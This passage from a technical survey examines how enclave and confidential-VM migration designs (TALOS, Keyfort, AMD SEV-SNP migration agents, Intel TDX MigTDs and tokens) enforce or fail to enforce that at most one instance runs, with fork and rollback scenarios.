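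Each machine runs a migration service inside an enclave. A trusted party, the orchestrator, certifies these services once, before any move. It also gives them a reference graph of the system calls (requests to the operating system) that the program should make while it reloads its state. A move then works like this:

1. The source's service suspends the program, encrypts its running state and sends it with a fresh random number.
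2. The destination's service starts the program, lets it load the state, and records its system calls and memory layout.
3. The destination's service combines a hash of this record with the random number, authenticates the result with a key that only the two services share, and returns it. This is the proof of execution.
4. The source's service calculates the value it expects. If the two match, it terminates the original program and records that the program has moved.

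Ordinary attestation covers the code an enclave starts with. The proof also covers what the program did while it restarted, so the source can detect a faulty or tampered restoration while it still has a good copy. The random number stops the host from replaying a proof from an earlier move.

Vasileaidis and colleagues built TALOS on Gramine, which runs ordinary applications inside SGX enclaves, and had to change only 30 lines of Gramine's code. They tested it on a small Xeon server with three kinds of program, from self-contained ones to ones with shared memory and open files, and ran each kind 1,000 times. They report a total time of about 550 milliseconds, but the phases in their breakdown add up to about 807 milliseconds. Excluding network delays, TALOS took about twice as long as rsync, a common file-copying tool with no comparable protections. They also ported the proof mechanism to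 Keystone, an open-source enclave system for RISC-V processors. Tracing system calls there slowed the program by 1.57%, and inspecting its memory took 868 milliseconds.

The security evaluation is purely theoretical and consists of five short games in which an attacker tries to replay a move, clone the program onto an unapproved machine, start several instances, or alter the program or its state. None of the games includes an attacker who discards the last message or restarts the source from an old file.

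TALOS tries to enforce the at-most-one rule with a registry. Each migration service keeps one entry per program measurement and refuses to start a second instance. But the registry covers only programs that the service itself starts. The host can launch the same program file directly, and on SGX that instance can derive the same sealing key. TALOS also carries counter values over as offsets, as Alder's library does, but none of its published algorithms deletes the source's counters. An old file on the source could therefore still match. (The test server cannot have used Intel's counters in any case, as Intel does not offer them on server hardware.)

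The order of the steps can also leave a duplicate. The destination marks the program as active when it sends the proof, without waiting for the source's approval. If the host discards the proof, the source cannot determine whether the program is running elsewhere. In Vasileaidis and colleagues' design, the source aborts when verification fails. Two instances will run if the suspended program then resumes, and the paper does not specify whether it does.

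TALOS therefore satisfies the at-most-one rule only if the messages arrive and the host starts programs through the migration service. A breach may also go undetected. The proof of execution exposes a program that restarted wrongly, but a second instance that restarted correctly would pass the same check.

*On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (Wilde, Briongos and colleagues, 2026) describes Keyfort, an extension of Keystone that uses the opposite order. The source machine's firmware destroys the old enclave before the new one may process any input. Waiting for the destination's final acknowledgment before destroying the old enclave would make recovery automatic, but Wilde and colleagues rejected this because lost messages could leave both enclaves active for a time. By default, Keyfort's firmware also allows only one instance of a program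 on a machine, even when the host launches instances directly, and only Intel could add such a check to SGX.

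## AMD SEV-SNP and its migration agents

When an AMD confidential virtual machine (the guest) leaves a machine in the ordinary way, the firmware of AMD's security coprocessor releases the guest's keys and makes the old copy unable to run. The firmware on the receiving machine does not limit how often those keys may be used. AMD leaves that to a migration agent, a trusted virtual machine that decides whether and where a guest may move, but does not specify how an agent must behave.

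### From firmware commands to an agent

AMD developed Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) in 2016 and a second version, SEV-ES, a year later. Both put migration in the coprocessor. *AMD Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV)*, a page from the documentation of QEMU, an open-source program for running virtual machines, lists migration and snapshots among the firmware's commands. The source's hypervisor calls "send" commands, and the destination's hypervisor calls matching "receive" commands. *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP Software Interface* (Paradžik, Derek and Horvat, 2024) explains that the source's firmware had to authenticate the destination's firmware before it transferred the guest's context, which is the record of keys, settings and counters that the firmware keeps for each guest.

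Under that arrangement, AMD coded the rules for accepting a destination into the firmware. An owner may have other requirements, such as which country the machine is in or whether the guest has already gone somewhere else. AMD also designed SEV and SEV-ES for a hypervisor that might have bugs but was not malicious. For SEV-SNP, introduced in 2020, AMD assumes a hostile hypervisor and lets the migration agent decide whether to accept a destination. The agent is an SEV-SNP guest, so its code is measured and a customer can inspect it.

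AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025), revision 1.57, gives the details. Some of them may have changed, because AMD has since issued revisions 1.58 and 1.59. An archive of processor manuals, kib.kiev.ua, lists those revisions with file dates of July 2025 and August 2026.

### The policy bit and the binding at launch

A guest's owner supplies a policy at launch. One bit, MIGRATE_MA, determines whether the guest may have a migration agent. Nobody can change the policy during the guest's lifetime. It moves with the guest, and the firmware on each new machine enforces it.

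The hypervisor starts the launch and names the agent. The firmware rejects the pairing if the policy bit is 0. It also rejects an agent that has an agent of its own, so an agent cannot be moved the way its guests can. Otherwise the firmware writes the agent's report ID, a random number that identifies one running instance in attestation reports, into the guest's context. Each guest can have only one agent, although several guests can share the same one.

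The hypervisor picks the migration agent, so the guest's owner has to check the choice. The guest's attestation report contains the guest's report ID and the agent's. The owner also needs a report from the agent, with that same agent ID and a measurement of agent code that the owner trusts. AMD counts the agent as part of the guest's trusted computing base and advises anyone who verifies a guest's report to verify the agent's as well.

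A guest may still be able to move when the policy bit is set to 0. AMD's definitions of the individual messages allow a guest without an agent to export itself and to restore itself on the destination with another message, although AMD states in its overview of migration that nobody can export a guest that started without an agent, so it must shut down before it can move. Only code at the highest of the guest's four internal privilege levels may perform the export and restore. An owner who wants a guest that can never move therefore has to set the bit to 0 and also check that the guest's most privileged code never requests an export.

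### Packing the memory and exporting the context

A migration without the guest's help runs in this order:

1. The hypervisor asks the firmware to swap out every page of the guest's memory. The firmware decrypts each page and re-encrypts it under the guest's offline key, a random key from the launch. The hypervisor can then store or send the result.
2. For each page, the firmware records an authentication tag, the page's address and its permissions in a 64-byte entry. These entries fill pages of their own, which the hypervisor swaps out in the same way until a single page of entries is left. The firmware can store the entry for that last page, the root entry, in the guest's context.
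3. The hypervisor asks the agent to export the guest. The agent sends a request to the firmware, which checks that the guest is running and that its context contains this agent's report ID. The firmware then sends the context to the agent over an encrypted channel.
4. The agent sends the context to an agent on the destination.
5. The destination's hypervisor creates an empty context, and the agent there asks the firmware to import the guest into it.
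6. The hypervisor swaps the pages back in. The firmware checks each page against its entry, and the guest can resume.

The root entry protects the guest's whole memory. A guest with 16 GB has about 4.2 million pages of 4 KB. Their entries fill 65,536 pages, the entries for those pages fill 1,024, and the next two levels fill 16 pages and one page. If the hypervisor changes a single byte or substitutes an older version of a page, a tag fails to match somewhere between that page and the root entry. The firmware also marks an entry as invalid once it has loaded the page, so the hypervisor cannot load the same page into the guest again.

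The context fits into one 4 KB message. It contains the offline key, the keys for the guest's messages to the firmware, the message counters, the policy, the launch measurement and a root key for the guest's files. The key that encrypts the guest's working memory is not included, because the destination's firmware generates a new one. Anyone who has both the context and the encrypted pages can rebuild the complete guest. The hypervisor already has the pages, so the guest's secrecy depends on the agent keeping the context from the hypervisor.

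### What stops the source

Whether the firmware stops the source guest depends on a flag in the export request:

| Kind of migration | Source guest after the export | What must stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Without the guest's help | Cannot run on that machine | The firmware |
| With the guest's help | Can still run | Migration code inside the guest |

AMD does not assign the job to the agent in either case.

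AMD offers the second kind, guest-assisted migration, because it is faster. When the guest launches, the hypervisor marks some of its pages as a migration image, a small program that can rebuild the guest from pages it receives. The firmware measures this image separately. To migrate the guest, the cloud provider launches only the migration image on the destination. If the image's measurement matches the one recorded in the incoming guest's context, the firmware there replaces the image's context with the guest's. Meanwhile, the source guest stays runnable so that it can send its own memory.

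The destination's firmware marks the guest as running as soon as it accepts the context. From then until the source guest stops itself, the firmware on both machines allows the guest to run. AMD expects the migration code to make the source guest "not runnable" once it has finished, but lists no firmware check to confirm this. In guest-assisted migration, as in Gu and colleagues' self-destructing SGX enclaves, the at-most-one rule therefore depends on correct code inside the program that moves.

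The agent chooses the flag, so a dishonest agent could keep the source running by requesting a guest-assisted export. The firmware leaves the root entry out of such an export, and the ordinary import procedure rejects a context without that entry. But AMD warns hypervisor developers that an agent could alter at least one setting in a context that passes through it. A dishonest agent that can edit the context and has the offline key could work with the hypervisor to supply the missing entry and get past the import check.

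AMD does not explain how the firmware makes an exported guest unable to run. Its table of guest states lists new, launching and running guests, but not exported ones. AMD therefore also does not say whether an agent may export the same guest twice.

### One context, two imports

An agent does not need a second export to create a duplicate, because it could import one exported context twice. Before an import, the firmware checks that the hypervisor has supplied a valid, empty context page and that the incoming context has a root entry. AMD lists no check for a particular destination chip, a single-use number or an earlier import of the same context. A dishonest agent could therefore fork the wallet:

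1. On machine A, the hypervisor swaps out the wallet's memory with "balance 100" in it. The agent exports the context, and A's firmware stops the wallet.
2. The agent sends the context to agents on machines B and C.
3. Both agents import it, and the host gives both machines the same encrypted pages.
4. The wallet on B pays 60 to Ann while the wallet on C pays 60 to Bob.

The firmware on all three machines has followed its rules. The agent could even import the context into a new guest on A, because the firmware disabled only the old one. AMD defines no command for cancelling an export, so importing the context again on the source looks like the only way to recover a guest after a failed move, but doing so creates a fork if the destination did receive the context.

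If the agent keeps the context and the host keeps the pages, they can also roll the guest back by restoring that checkpoint, even a year later. *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* says that SEV's controls over a guest's lifecycle defend against rollback and cloning. For SEV-SNP's export and import messages, that defence works only if the agent gives each context to one destination and then erases it. In Intel's TDX, by contrast, firmware on both machines enforces the handover.

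An honest agent could enforce the at-most-one rule with a fairly short procedure. It would attest the agent on the destination, export the guest with the guest-assisted flag off, send the context once and wipe its own copy. The receiving agent would import the context once and wipe it too. Sending the context would be the commit point, and a failure at that moment could lose the guest. An agent that saves the context to disk to avoid this loss needs a way to tell whether its saved records are current, which is the rollback problem again. AMD's specification leaves the transfer between agents and its security out of scope. One agent can therefore prevent duplicates while another allows them, even though both meet the firmware's requirements, and the owner has to read their code to tell which is which.

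### The root key for a guest's own files

SEV-SNP has a built-in solution to one problem that Alder and colleagues had to solve in software for SGX, which was how to keep sealed files readable after a move. A guest can ask the firmware for a sealing key and choose what the firmware derives it from:

- A key derived from the chip's secret works only on that chip.
- A key derived from the cloud provider's secret can work on other machines for which AMD has issued that provider's key.
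- A key derived from the guest's root key works wherever the guest goes, because the root key is part of the exported context.

When deriving a key, the firmware always mixes in some launch details, such as the owner's signing key if there is one. The guest can ask it to add others, such as the launch measurement. If the wallet seals its file under a key derived from the root key, the host can copy the file from A to B unchanged and the wallet can open it there.

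The firmware generates a random root key at launch, and the agent can replace it with its own during the launch. AMD lists no check that the agent's root key is new. An agent could therefore give the same root key to two guests that the host launches from the same image with the same settings. Both guests would derive the same sealing keys and open the same files, creating a fork without any migration.

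An agent can prevent this by never reusing a root key, but then a guest that crashes cannot reopen its own files, because it gets a different key at its next launch. To allow restarts, the agent has to store root keys and reissue them, and it must first establish that the previous instance is gone. The guest also cannot detect a rollback from the root key, so it still needs a counter on another machine.

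Keys derived from the chip have the same weakness as SGX's sealing keys. After the wallet has left A, a new guest launched there from the same image can derive the old key. A program that must have only one instance should not encrypt its state with such a key unless it can check with something else whether it has moved away.

### What the formal analysis proved

Paradžik and colleagues tested the firmware's interface with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol and can prove that a model of it allows none. They modelled the guest, its owner, the migration agent and the firmware as interacting state machines. The simulated attacker controls the hypervisor and the network, and can launch any number of guests and issue firmware commands in any order. They worked from revision 1.55 of AMD's specification and consulted published source code where the specification was unclear.

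They specified nearly a hundred properties, and most of the critical ones held. For example, they proved that an attacker cannot replay an agent's message to install the same root key in two guests. This result covers a hostile hypervisor but not a dishonest agent that issues the same key twice. When they removed the check on the root entry from the model, the attacker could roll the guest back to an older memory image, so the check is necessary.

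The model does not test whether agents prevent forks, because the team assumed that the two agents share a channel on which an attacker cannot read, change or replay messages. Each exported context therefore arrives at most once. When the team allowed replays, the attacker obtained the key that protects the guest's messages to the firmware. Two guests restored from one context start with the same keys and counters, so they can encrypt different data with the same key and counter value, which makes ciphers of this type insecure. A duplicate can therefore expose the guest's secrets as well as break the at-most-one rule.

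The model allows at most two migrations and leaves out guest-assisted migration, so the proofs do not cover the mode in which the source guest must stop itself. It also leaves out firmware updates and assumes perfect cryptography.

The main weakness that Paradžik and colleagues found is that messages between a guest and the firmware are not tied to a particular machine. Each message has a sequence number and is encrypted under a key that the guest shares with the firmware, but both the key and the message counter migrate with the guest. AMD's message format would allow the following attack, for example:

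1. A bank sends the wallet on machine A a random number and asks for an attestation report that includes it.
2. A's firmware signs a report that names chip A. The hypervisor holds back the firmware's reply.
3. The host migrates the wallet to machine B.
4. The hypervisor delivers the reply. The wallet accepts it, because the key and the sequence number are correct, and forwards the report to the bank.

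The bank now has a genuine report containing the bank's random number, but the report describes a machine the wallet has left. If A has up-to-date firmware and B does not, the bank will trust the wallet on a machine it would have rejected. A service that enforces the at-most-one rule by recording which chip each program runs on would likewise record the wrong chip.

Paradžik and colleagues call their results formal attacks and believe the attacks are consistent with both the specification and the real firmware. They could not test them on hardware because open-source tools did not yet fully support SEV-SNP live migration.

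In an earlier version of the paper, Paradžik and colleagues suggested "slight modifications" to the design that would let third parties detect when a guest has migrated to a vulnerable platform. In the revised version, they are more cautious about a complete fix because one is hard to combine with seamless migration. Part of the difficulty is that a guest normally doesn't need to know it has moved. If the firmware accepted only messages meant for its own chip, a request under way during a migration would fail, and the guest would have to notice and resend it.

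AMD had not made such a change by January 2025. In revision 1.57, the message header still has no field for the platform, the message keys and counters still migrate, and the attestation report has no field that records a migration. The list of changes since revision 1.55 doesn't include one either.

A third party can still find some evidence of a move by requesting a second report. The firmware gives an imported guest a new report ID, and a report requested after the move contains the new chip's identifier. But a guest also gets a new report ID when it restarts, and AMD lets the hypervisor replace the chip's identifier with zeros in every report. If the hypervisor does this, the bank could see that the report ID had changed but could not tell from those two fields whether the wallet had moved or restarted.

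### Linux, QEMU and the missing migration code

The firmware interface is of little use without a hypervisor that supports it. On Linux, that support is split between QEMU and KVM, the hypervisor built into the kernel. *SNP Live Migration with guest-memfd & mirror VM*, Gupta's 2024 presentation for AMD, describes two unfinished designs for live migration.

Both use the Secure VM Service Module (SVSM) to pack the guest's private memory for transfer, since the host cannot read that memory and code inside the guest has to do it. *AMD SEV-SNP* describes the SVSM as a small piece of trusted code that runs at the guest's highest privilege level. The firmware measures it at launch, and the guest's operating system cannot read or change its memory. The SVSM is therefore better protected than the control thread in Gu and colleagues' enclaves.

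The SVSM needs processor time while the guest carries on with its normal work, and the two designs differ in how they provide it:

- A mirror VM is a second, temporary virtual machine that shares the guest's memory and runs only the SVSM. The host keeps track of which pages have changed, and the SVSM packs them. QEMU can add more virtual processors to the mirror if the transfer is too slow.
- Shadow vCPUs are extra virtual processors inside the original virtual machine. They also run the SVSM, so no second machine is necessary.

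A mirror VM is a second virtual machine with access to the guest's memory, but it does not break the at-most-one rule because it runs the migration helper and never the guest's own programs.

The mirror VM could not share the guest's private memory because guest_memfd, the part of Linux that manages that memory, tied it to a single virtual machine. Linux developers had proposed a patch to allow sharing, and Gupta asked them for more input. Shadow vCPUs avoided this problem, and the QEMU code to run migration threads on them was complete, but KVM still needed a way to reserve separate identification numbers for the extra processors. For both designs, Gupta also listed the task of starting the extra processors at the highest privilege level.

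Gupta's plan begins with a handshake in which the two guests attest each other and exchange migration keys. The guest's memory and processor state follow, and a final check confirms that they arrived intact. The list of tasks does not include disabling the source, perhaps only because the slides are brief, but the at-most-one rule depends on that step. In both designs the source guest has to keep running while the SVSM copies its memory, so an export that disables it at the start would not work. Either the SVSM or the firmware has to stop the guest later in the process, before the destination starts.

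Gupta also proposed a common Linux interface for migrating confidential virtual machines on processors from different makers. It would cover attesting the destination, protecting data in transit, and both pre-copy and post-copy transfer. Post-copy would make the timing of the source's shutdown stricter, because the helper on the source would have to keep sending pages after the guest's own programs had permanently stopped there.

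The slides date from 2024, so they cannot show whether either design has since reached a released version of Linux or QEMU. Even a finished version would not suit every guest. In the simpler deployments that *AMD SEV-SNP* describes, there is no SVSM and the guest's operating system runs at the highest privilege level. The migration code would then have the same privileges as the operating system, and an attacker who took over the kernel could tamper with the code that is supposed to stop the source.

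## Intel TDX: choosing one destination and giving it the keys

An AMD migration agent receives a guest's whole context, and its code determines how many machines can restore that guest. In an April draft of its specification for migrating trust domains (TDs), Intel (2026) instead has a small trusted virtual machine, the Migration TD (MigTD), choose the destination and has firmware stop the source. The MigTDs on the two machines first determine which machine can decrypt the TD's state. The firmware on both machines then uses start and abort tokens to control where the TD may run.

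### The module, the MigTD and the hypervisor

The TDX Module is the Intel-signed firmware that manages every TD on a machine. During a move, it generates the keys, encrypts the TD's memory and processor state on the source, and decrypts both on the destination. Intel added migration after version 1.0 of the module, and Google reviewed the addition with Intel in 2025 for *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration*.

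The MigTD checks whether the other platform satisfies a migration policy, and it passes keys between the two modules. The TD's memory does not go through the MigTD.

The hypervisor starts the move, calls the module's functions and carries the encrypted data across the network. It is untrusted, as in the other designs. It can copy the data to any number of machines, but it has no key to decrypt the data.

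Migration doesn't depend on any software inside the TD, and the TD isn't directly notified that it is moving. Alder and colleagues' SGX library needs the application to cooperate, whereas a TD can't prepare for a move or block it. A customer who wants to restrict where a TD can go has to do so when the TD launches.

### Binding a MigTD before the launch is complete

A TD can migrate only if the host sets its "migratable" attribute when initializing it. The host must also bind a MigTD to the TD, which lets the MigTD read some of the TD's settings and read and write its migration keys. One MigTD can serve several TDs. A MigTD can't migrate, much as an AMD agent can't have an agent of its own.

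The host can bind a MigTD while building the TD, before the module finalizes the TD's measurement. It can instead pre-bind, registering the hash of the expected MigTD during the build and binding a running one later. With pre-binding, the MigTD needs to exist only briefly. Intel's *Trust Domain Extension (TDX) Migration TD Design Guide* (2023) describes a flow in which the host launches the MigTD when a migration begins and can shut it down once the modules have their keys.

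The destination host creates an empty TD and binds the local MigTD to it before importing anything. The module there generates new keys for the TD's working memory, so the source's memory key doesn't need to be sent. The MigTDs exchange keys only to protect the transfer.

### Attesting the other side and checking the policy

Any vendor may write a MigTD, so the details of the next step can vary. Intel describes a version based on TLS, the protocol that secures web connections:

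1. The two MigTDs connect through the network that their hosts provide.
2. Each MigTD obtains a quote, which is an attestation that other machines can verify, and includes it in the certificate it presents.
3. Each verifies the other's quote, and together they derive transport keys for an encrypted channel.
4. Each checks the other platform against its migration policy.

A policy can specify the security versions and features a platform must have, and which MigTDs are acceptable on the other side. A MigTD can also read the TD's settings to check that they suit the destination. Intel does not strictly require this, because the module makes similar checks during the import. Intel also states that TDX enforces no specific policy, so whoever writes the MigTD decides what the policy contains. A MigTD that accepted every genuine TDX machine would still follow the specification.

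An attacker who could forge a quote could pose as an acceptable destination. But even perfect attestation does not single out one destination, because a data centre may have a thousand machines running the same MigTD, all able to produce equally valid quotes. Something other than attestation has to limit the source to one of them.

### Two keys, one for each direction

The modules protect the transfer with AES-256-GCM, which encrypts data with a 256-bit key and adds a tag that exposes tampering. Each direction has its own key. The source's module encrypts the TD's state with the forward key, and the destination's module uses the backward key for messages to the source, such as the token that cancels a move.

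To migrate the wallet from machine A to machine B, the MigTDs exchange these keys as follows:

1. The MigTD on A reads the forward key from A's module, and the MigTD on B reads the backward key from B's module.
2. They send each other these keys over the encrypted channel.
3. The MigTD on B writes the forward key into the settings of the empty TD as its decryption key. The MigTD on A does the same with the backward key in the wallet's settings.
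4. When the host starts the migration session, each module copies both keys into working keys, which it uses until the session ends.

In the glossary of the April draft, the source's MigTD generates the session key, but in both the detailed sections and the design guide, the modules generate the keys. This matters because the way the modules generate keys helps prevent duplicates.

AES-GCM needs a different starting value for every message under the same key, a rule that duplicated AMD guests break. Intel builds this 96-bit value from a 64-bit counter that begins at 1, a 16-bit stream number and 16 zero bits. Streams let the host send several batches of memory in parallel. Both directions have a stream 0, so A and B need separate keys to keep their first messages from using the same starting value under the same key.

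### One key, one peer

Because the host can copy the encrypted data anywhere, the forward key determines which machines can rebuild the TD. Intel therefore forbids a MigTD to send the same key to more than one peer, and warns that breaking this rule may let an attacker migrate one TD to several destinations. For the wallet, the attack would work like this:

1. The MigTD on A reads the forward key and sends it to the MigTDs on B and C.
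2. Each of them writes the key into an empty TD.
3. A's module stops the wallet and exports it with "balance 100". The host delivers the same encrypted data to B and C.
4. The wallet on B pays 60 to Ann while the wallet on C pays 60 to Bob.

A's module correctly exported the wallet once and stopped it. But B and C each receive a complete, valid set of messages, including the start token, because the forward key authenticates that too. The tokens can't stop two destinations that share a key from running at the same time, though they can stop the source from running alongside a destination.

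A MigTD could break the rule even if its programmer meant no harm. Suppose it sends the forward key K1 to B, the connection drops, and the cloud's management software chooses C instead. If the MigTD has kept K1 in memory and sends it again, B and C could both have it, because B may have received the key even though A never got a reply.

The module makes the correct procedure easy, because it generates a new forward key every time a MigTD reads one. If a MigTD reads the key again before trying C, it gets K2. A's module then encrypts the wallet with K2, so B can't decrypt it with K1. The module also generates a new key at the start of each migration session, when the MigTDs must write new decryption keys too, so B can't use K1 to decrypt a later migration either.

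However, the module does not track where a key goes after a MigTD reads it, so a MigTD that reads K1 once and sends it twice defeats the protection. The at-most-one rule depends on the MigTD's code at this point, although firmware enforces the rest of the handover.

The receiving MigTD needs to be just as reliable, because it also has the forward key and Intel describes no check that would stop it from writing that key into two empty TDs on the same machine. A MigTD that kept the key after the move could also help the host restore a recording of the transfer months later, as a misbehaving AMD agent could do with a stored context. The modules destroy their own copies of the keys when the host tears down the TD or new keys replace them, but this doesn't affect copies in a MigTD's memory.

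These keys also protect secrecy. Anyone with the forward key and a recording of the transfer can read all the memory the TD sent. A MigTD receives much less than an AMD agent, but a dishonest one working with the host could therefore do similar damage.

### What the attestation reveals

A customer can't observe the key exchange, so they need to judge the MigTD before giving the TD any secrets. The TD's attestation contains two relevant items.

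One is the migratable attribute. If it is 0, the TD can't use this migration mechanism at all.

The other is a hash of the MigTD's own attestation report. The customer compares it with the hash of a MigTD whose code they trust. But whoever binds the MigTD can choose which fields of the report go into the hash, so the same MigTD can have different hashes, and the customer needs to know which fields a given hash covers.

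The choice of fields matters most for the policy. A policy built into the MigTD is part of its launch measurement. The host may also configure the policy later, and Intel expects the MigTD's author to record such changes in runtime measurement registers, which a program can extend after launch. The hash should then include these registers. If the author or the host skips either step, the host could load a policy that accepts any machine, and the hash would not change.

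### Trusting the whole migration pool

Intel does not require a new attestation after a move, reasoning that the first one already covers the MigTD and its policy, which together determine where the TD may go. The TD's trusted computing base therefore includes every platform the TD could reach (the migration pool), along with each platform's module and MigTD.

Trust passes along a chain in such a pool. Suppose the policy on A requires security version 5 or higher, while the policy on B requires only version 3:

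1. The wallet moves from A to B, which has version 5.
2. The MigTD on B approves a move to C, which has version 3.

A would have rejected C, but A is no longer involved in the decision. A strict policy can prevent this by accepting only destinations whose MigTD has the same code and an equally strict policy. TDX allows but does not require such a policy.

The one-peer rule depends on the pool in the same way. Once the wallet is on B, B's MigTD handles the keys for the wallet's next move. A single faulty MigTD could fork every TD that passes through its machine, even if all the others in the pool are correct.

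A customer can still request a new attestation at any time. It will show the current platform's security versions and the hash of its MigTD, because the module recalculates that hash at the start of each import. But the host decides when to move the TD, and the software inside typically doesn't detect the move, so neither the customer nor the TD has a signal to request a new attestation.

A new attestation can also be out of date when it arrives. A TD first gets a local report, which only the same platform can verify and turn into a quote. If the TD moves in between, verification fails on the new machine, and Intel expects the TD to request another report. This blocks part of the attack on AMD's design that Paradžik and colleagues found. However, nothing in the procedure appears to stop a host from obtaining the finished quote on A, moving the TD to B and only then delivering the quote, which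 would still describe A.

### Intel's sample MigTD

Intel publishes a MigTD written in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. Intel calls it "sample code to show the concept", so a cloud provider can't treat it as a finished product. The example commands launch it with only one virtual processor and 32 MB of memory.

The default production policy lists families of Intel server platforms and the security levels they must have. Anyone who builds the MigTD can substitute another policy file or another root certificate for checking quotes. If a peer fails the policy, the MigTD reports an error to the host and the modules do not get their keys. The hosts have eight seconds to connect the two MigTDs, and this limit is not configurable.

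The package also includes a tool that calculates a MigTD's hash from its program file and launch settings. Customers can use it to find the hash to expect in an attestation, if the host binds the MigTD with the matching selection of fields. They can also build the program themselves and compare the result, but the build is reproducible only with the same user name and source directory. Intel supplies a container that sets both.

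One build command in the instructions is risky to copy. It builds the MigTD in an alternative file format with a test option called "test_disable_ra_and_accept_all" ("ra" means remote attestation). A MigTD built with this option would give the forward key to a peer without proof that the peer was a real TDX machine. The option changes the program and therefore its measurement, so a customer who checks the hash would notice, but one who checks only the migratable attribute would not.

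### Moving the MigTD's job into firmware

*Intel Trust Domain Extensions (Intel TDX) Module Extension for Pre-Migration*, a November draft (Intel, 2025), proposes replacing the MigTD with an extension of the TDX Module. The extensions on the two machines attest each other, check the policy and exchange the same pair of keys. AMD did the opposite, moving this job from firmware to an agent.

The extension has no built-in migration policy. While building a TD, the host registers a hash of the TD's migration policy. The hash appears in the TD's attestation, and nobody can change it after the module finalizes the TD's measurement. At each move, the host supplies the full policy, and the module rejects it if its hash doesn't match the registered one.

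This would address the problem with A, B and C, because the wallet's original policy would apply to every move instead of whatever policy the current machine's MigTD has. But the policy could never be updated, so if researchers found a flaw in a platform it accepts, the customer might have to build a new TD to exclude that platform.

Customers could also no longer choose the MigTD. The same Intel extension would handle the keys of every migratable TD, and Intel includes it in the trusted computing base of each one. That removes the risk of a provider using a carelessly written MigTD, but a bug in the extension would affect every machine that uses it. The draft doesn't repeat the one-peer rule, and it describes the extension's internal design as an implementation detail that may change. Customers would presumably have to rely on Intel to send each key to only one peer, whereas with a MigTD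 they can at least insist on code they have read.

The draft is unfinished. It has not yet assigned the bit a host would read to check whether a module supports the extension, and it reserves space in the attestation for the hash of an audit log without defining the log's contents. A log of past moves would help a customer who wants to know where a TD has been.

In October 2026, Intel still listed the extension among the documents for community review, which it describes as "not final". The MigTD remains the established design. Intel adopted a baseline version of the migration specification in June 2026, and its interface reference from the same month still defines the data structures for binding a MigTD (Intel, 2026). The design guide for MigTD authors has not changed since December 2023.

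## Intel TDX: the tokens that decide which machine may run

Once the two MigTDs have exchanged their keys, the TDX Modules on the two machines must themselves ensure that at most one copy of the TD can run, because either host may be hostile. In the April draft, Intel specifies that after a migration the source TD or the destination TD may run, "but not both", even if an error aborts the move.

Each module keeps a state for every TD on its machine. The state determines which functions the host may call next and whether the TD's virtual processors may run. The module stores it in a control structure that no other software and no device can access directly, so the host can change the state only by calling functions in an order the module allows.

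### One TD, state by state

When the wallet moves from machine A to machine B, it passes through these states (Intel's names are in brackets):

| Step | Source on A | Destination on B | May the source run? | May the destination run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | Running normally (RUNNABLE) | An empty TD (UNINITIALIZED) | Yes | No |
| Live export | Running while the host copies its memory (LIVE_EXPORT) | Receiving memory (MEMORY_IMPORT) | Yes | No |
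| Pause | Stopped, with its memory frozen (PAUSED_EXPORT) | Receiving memory, then processor state (MEMORY_IMPORT, STATE_IMPORT) | No | No |
| A issues the start token | Stopped, and needs an abort token to resume (POST_EXPORT) | Waiting for the start token (STATE_IMPORT) | No | No |
| B accepts the start token | Unchanged (POST_EXPORT) | Ready, but not yet allowed to start (POST_IMPORT) | No | No |
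| Commit | Unchanged (POST_EXPORT) | Running while any remaining memory arrives (LIVE_IMPORT) | No | Yes |
| End | Stopped until the host removes it (POST_EXPORT) | Running normally (RUNNABLE) | No | Yes |

The host starts the session on A by exporting the settings that can't change after launch. Importing these settings on B initializes the empty TD there. The wallet then keeps working while the host copies its memory, usually in several rounds.

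A's module allows the pause only when all the wallet's virtual processors have stopped and no other function call involving the wallet is in progress. After the pause, nothing can write to the wallet's memory. The host then exports the processor registers and remaining settings, which it leaves until this point because they change while the wallet runs.

The wallet now runs on neither machine until the commit. Intel calls this interval the blackout. In a live migration, it is typically short enough for the wallet's network connections to survive. The same functions support cold migration, in which the host pauses the wallet before copying any of its memory. That pause usually lasts long enough to break the connections.

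### What the start token proves

The start token is a message from A's module to B's. It tells B's module that the wallet has stopped on A and that none of the pages exported so far is out of date. A's module issues it only if three conditions hold:

- The wallet is paused.
- The host has exported the wallet's processor state and settings.
- No page has changed since the host last exported it.

The last condition requires A's module to notice every change to a page that the host has already exported. By default it uses write-blocking:

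1. The host asks the module to make a page read-only, and then exports it. The module first checks that no processor core still has a cached address translation that would let the wallet write to the page.
2. If the wallet tries to write to the page, the processor stops it and returns control to the host.
3. The host asks the module to make the page writable again, and the wallet continues.
4. The module adds the page to a count of "dirty" pages, which have changed since their export. The host has to export the page again to bring the count down.

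If the count is above zero, the module does not issue the start token. The host controls when each page is copied, but it can't finish the move with an outdated copy of any page.

The April draft also describes a second method, which Intel had not yet released. It leaves the pages writable, and the processor marks each page that changes. After the pause, the module scans the wallet's entire memory for marked pages before it issues the token.

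Neither method ensures that the host has sent every page. A page that the host never exported doesn't count as dirty, so some of the wallet's memory may still be only on A when the token arrives. If the wallet needs such a page on B, the processor stops it until the host supplies the page. A host that never supplies it can make the wallet useless, but can't make it run with wrong data. Intel treats this as denial of service, which its design doesn't prevent.

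The rule is stricter for a TD that uses TDX Connect, which lets devices such as accelerators access a TD's private memory directly. The host must detach those devices before the pause, and the module will issue the token only after the host has exported every page.

### Keeping old pages out

The start token covers what A has exported, but the host controls what reaches B and in what order. Suppose one page holds the wallet's balance. The host exports it when the balance is 100, the wallet pays 60 to Ann, and the host exports the page again with a balance of 40. If B started with the first version, the migration itself would have rolled the wallet's balance back to 100.

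The modules transfer everything in bundles. A memory bundle holds up to 512 pages of 4 KB, or 2 MB, so a TD with 16 GB of memory needs at least 8,192 of them. The host can read each bundle's header but can't alter it undetected, because the module authenticates the header with the forward key. The module also authenticates each page together with its address and access permissions, so the host can't swap the balance page with another one.

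According to Intel's June interface specification, each header includes the number of the bundle's stream, its position in that stream and its epoch. An epoch is roughly one round of copying, and the host may transfer each page only once per epoch. A short message called an epoch token marks the start of the next epoch and gives the number of bundles A has exported since the session began. The start token is the last epoch token.

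A hostile host has several ways to try to get the old balance onto B:

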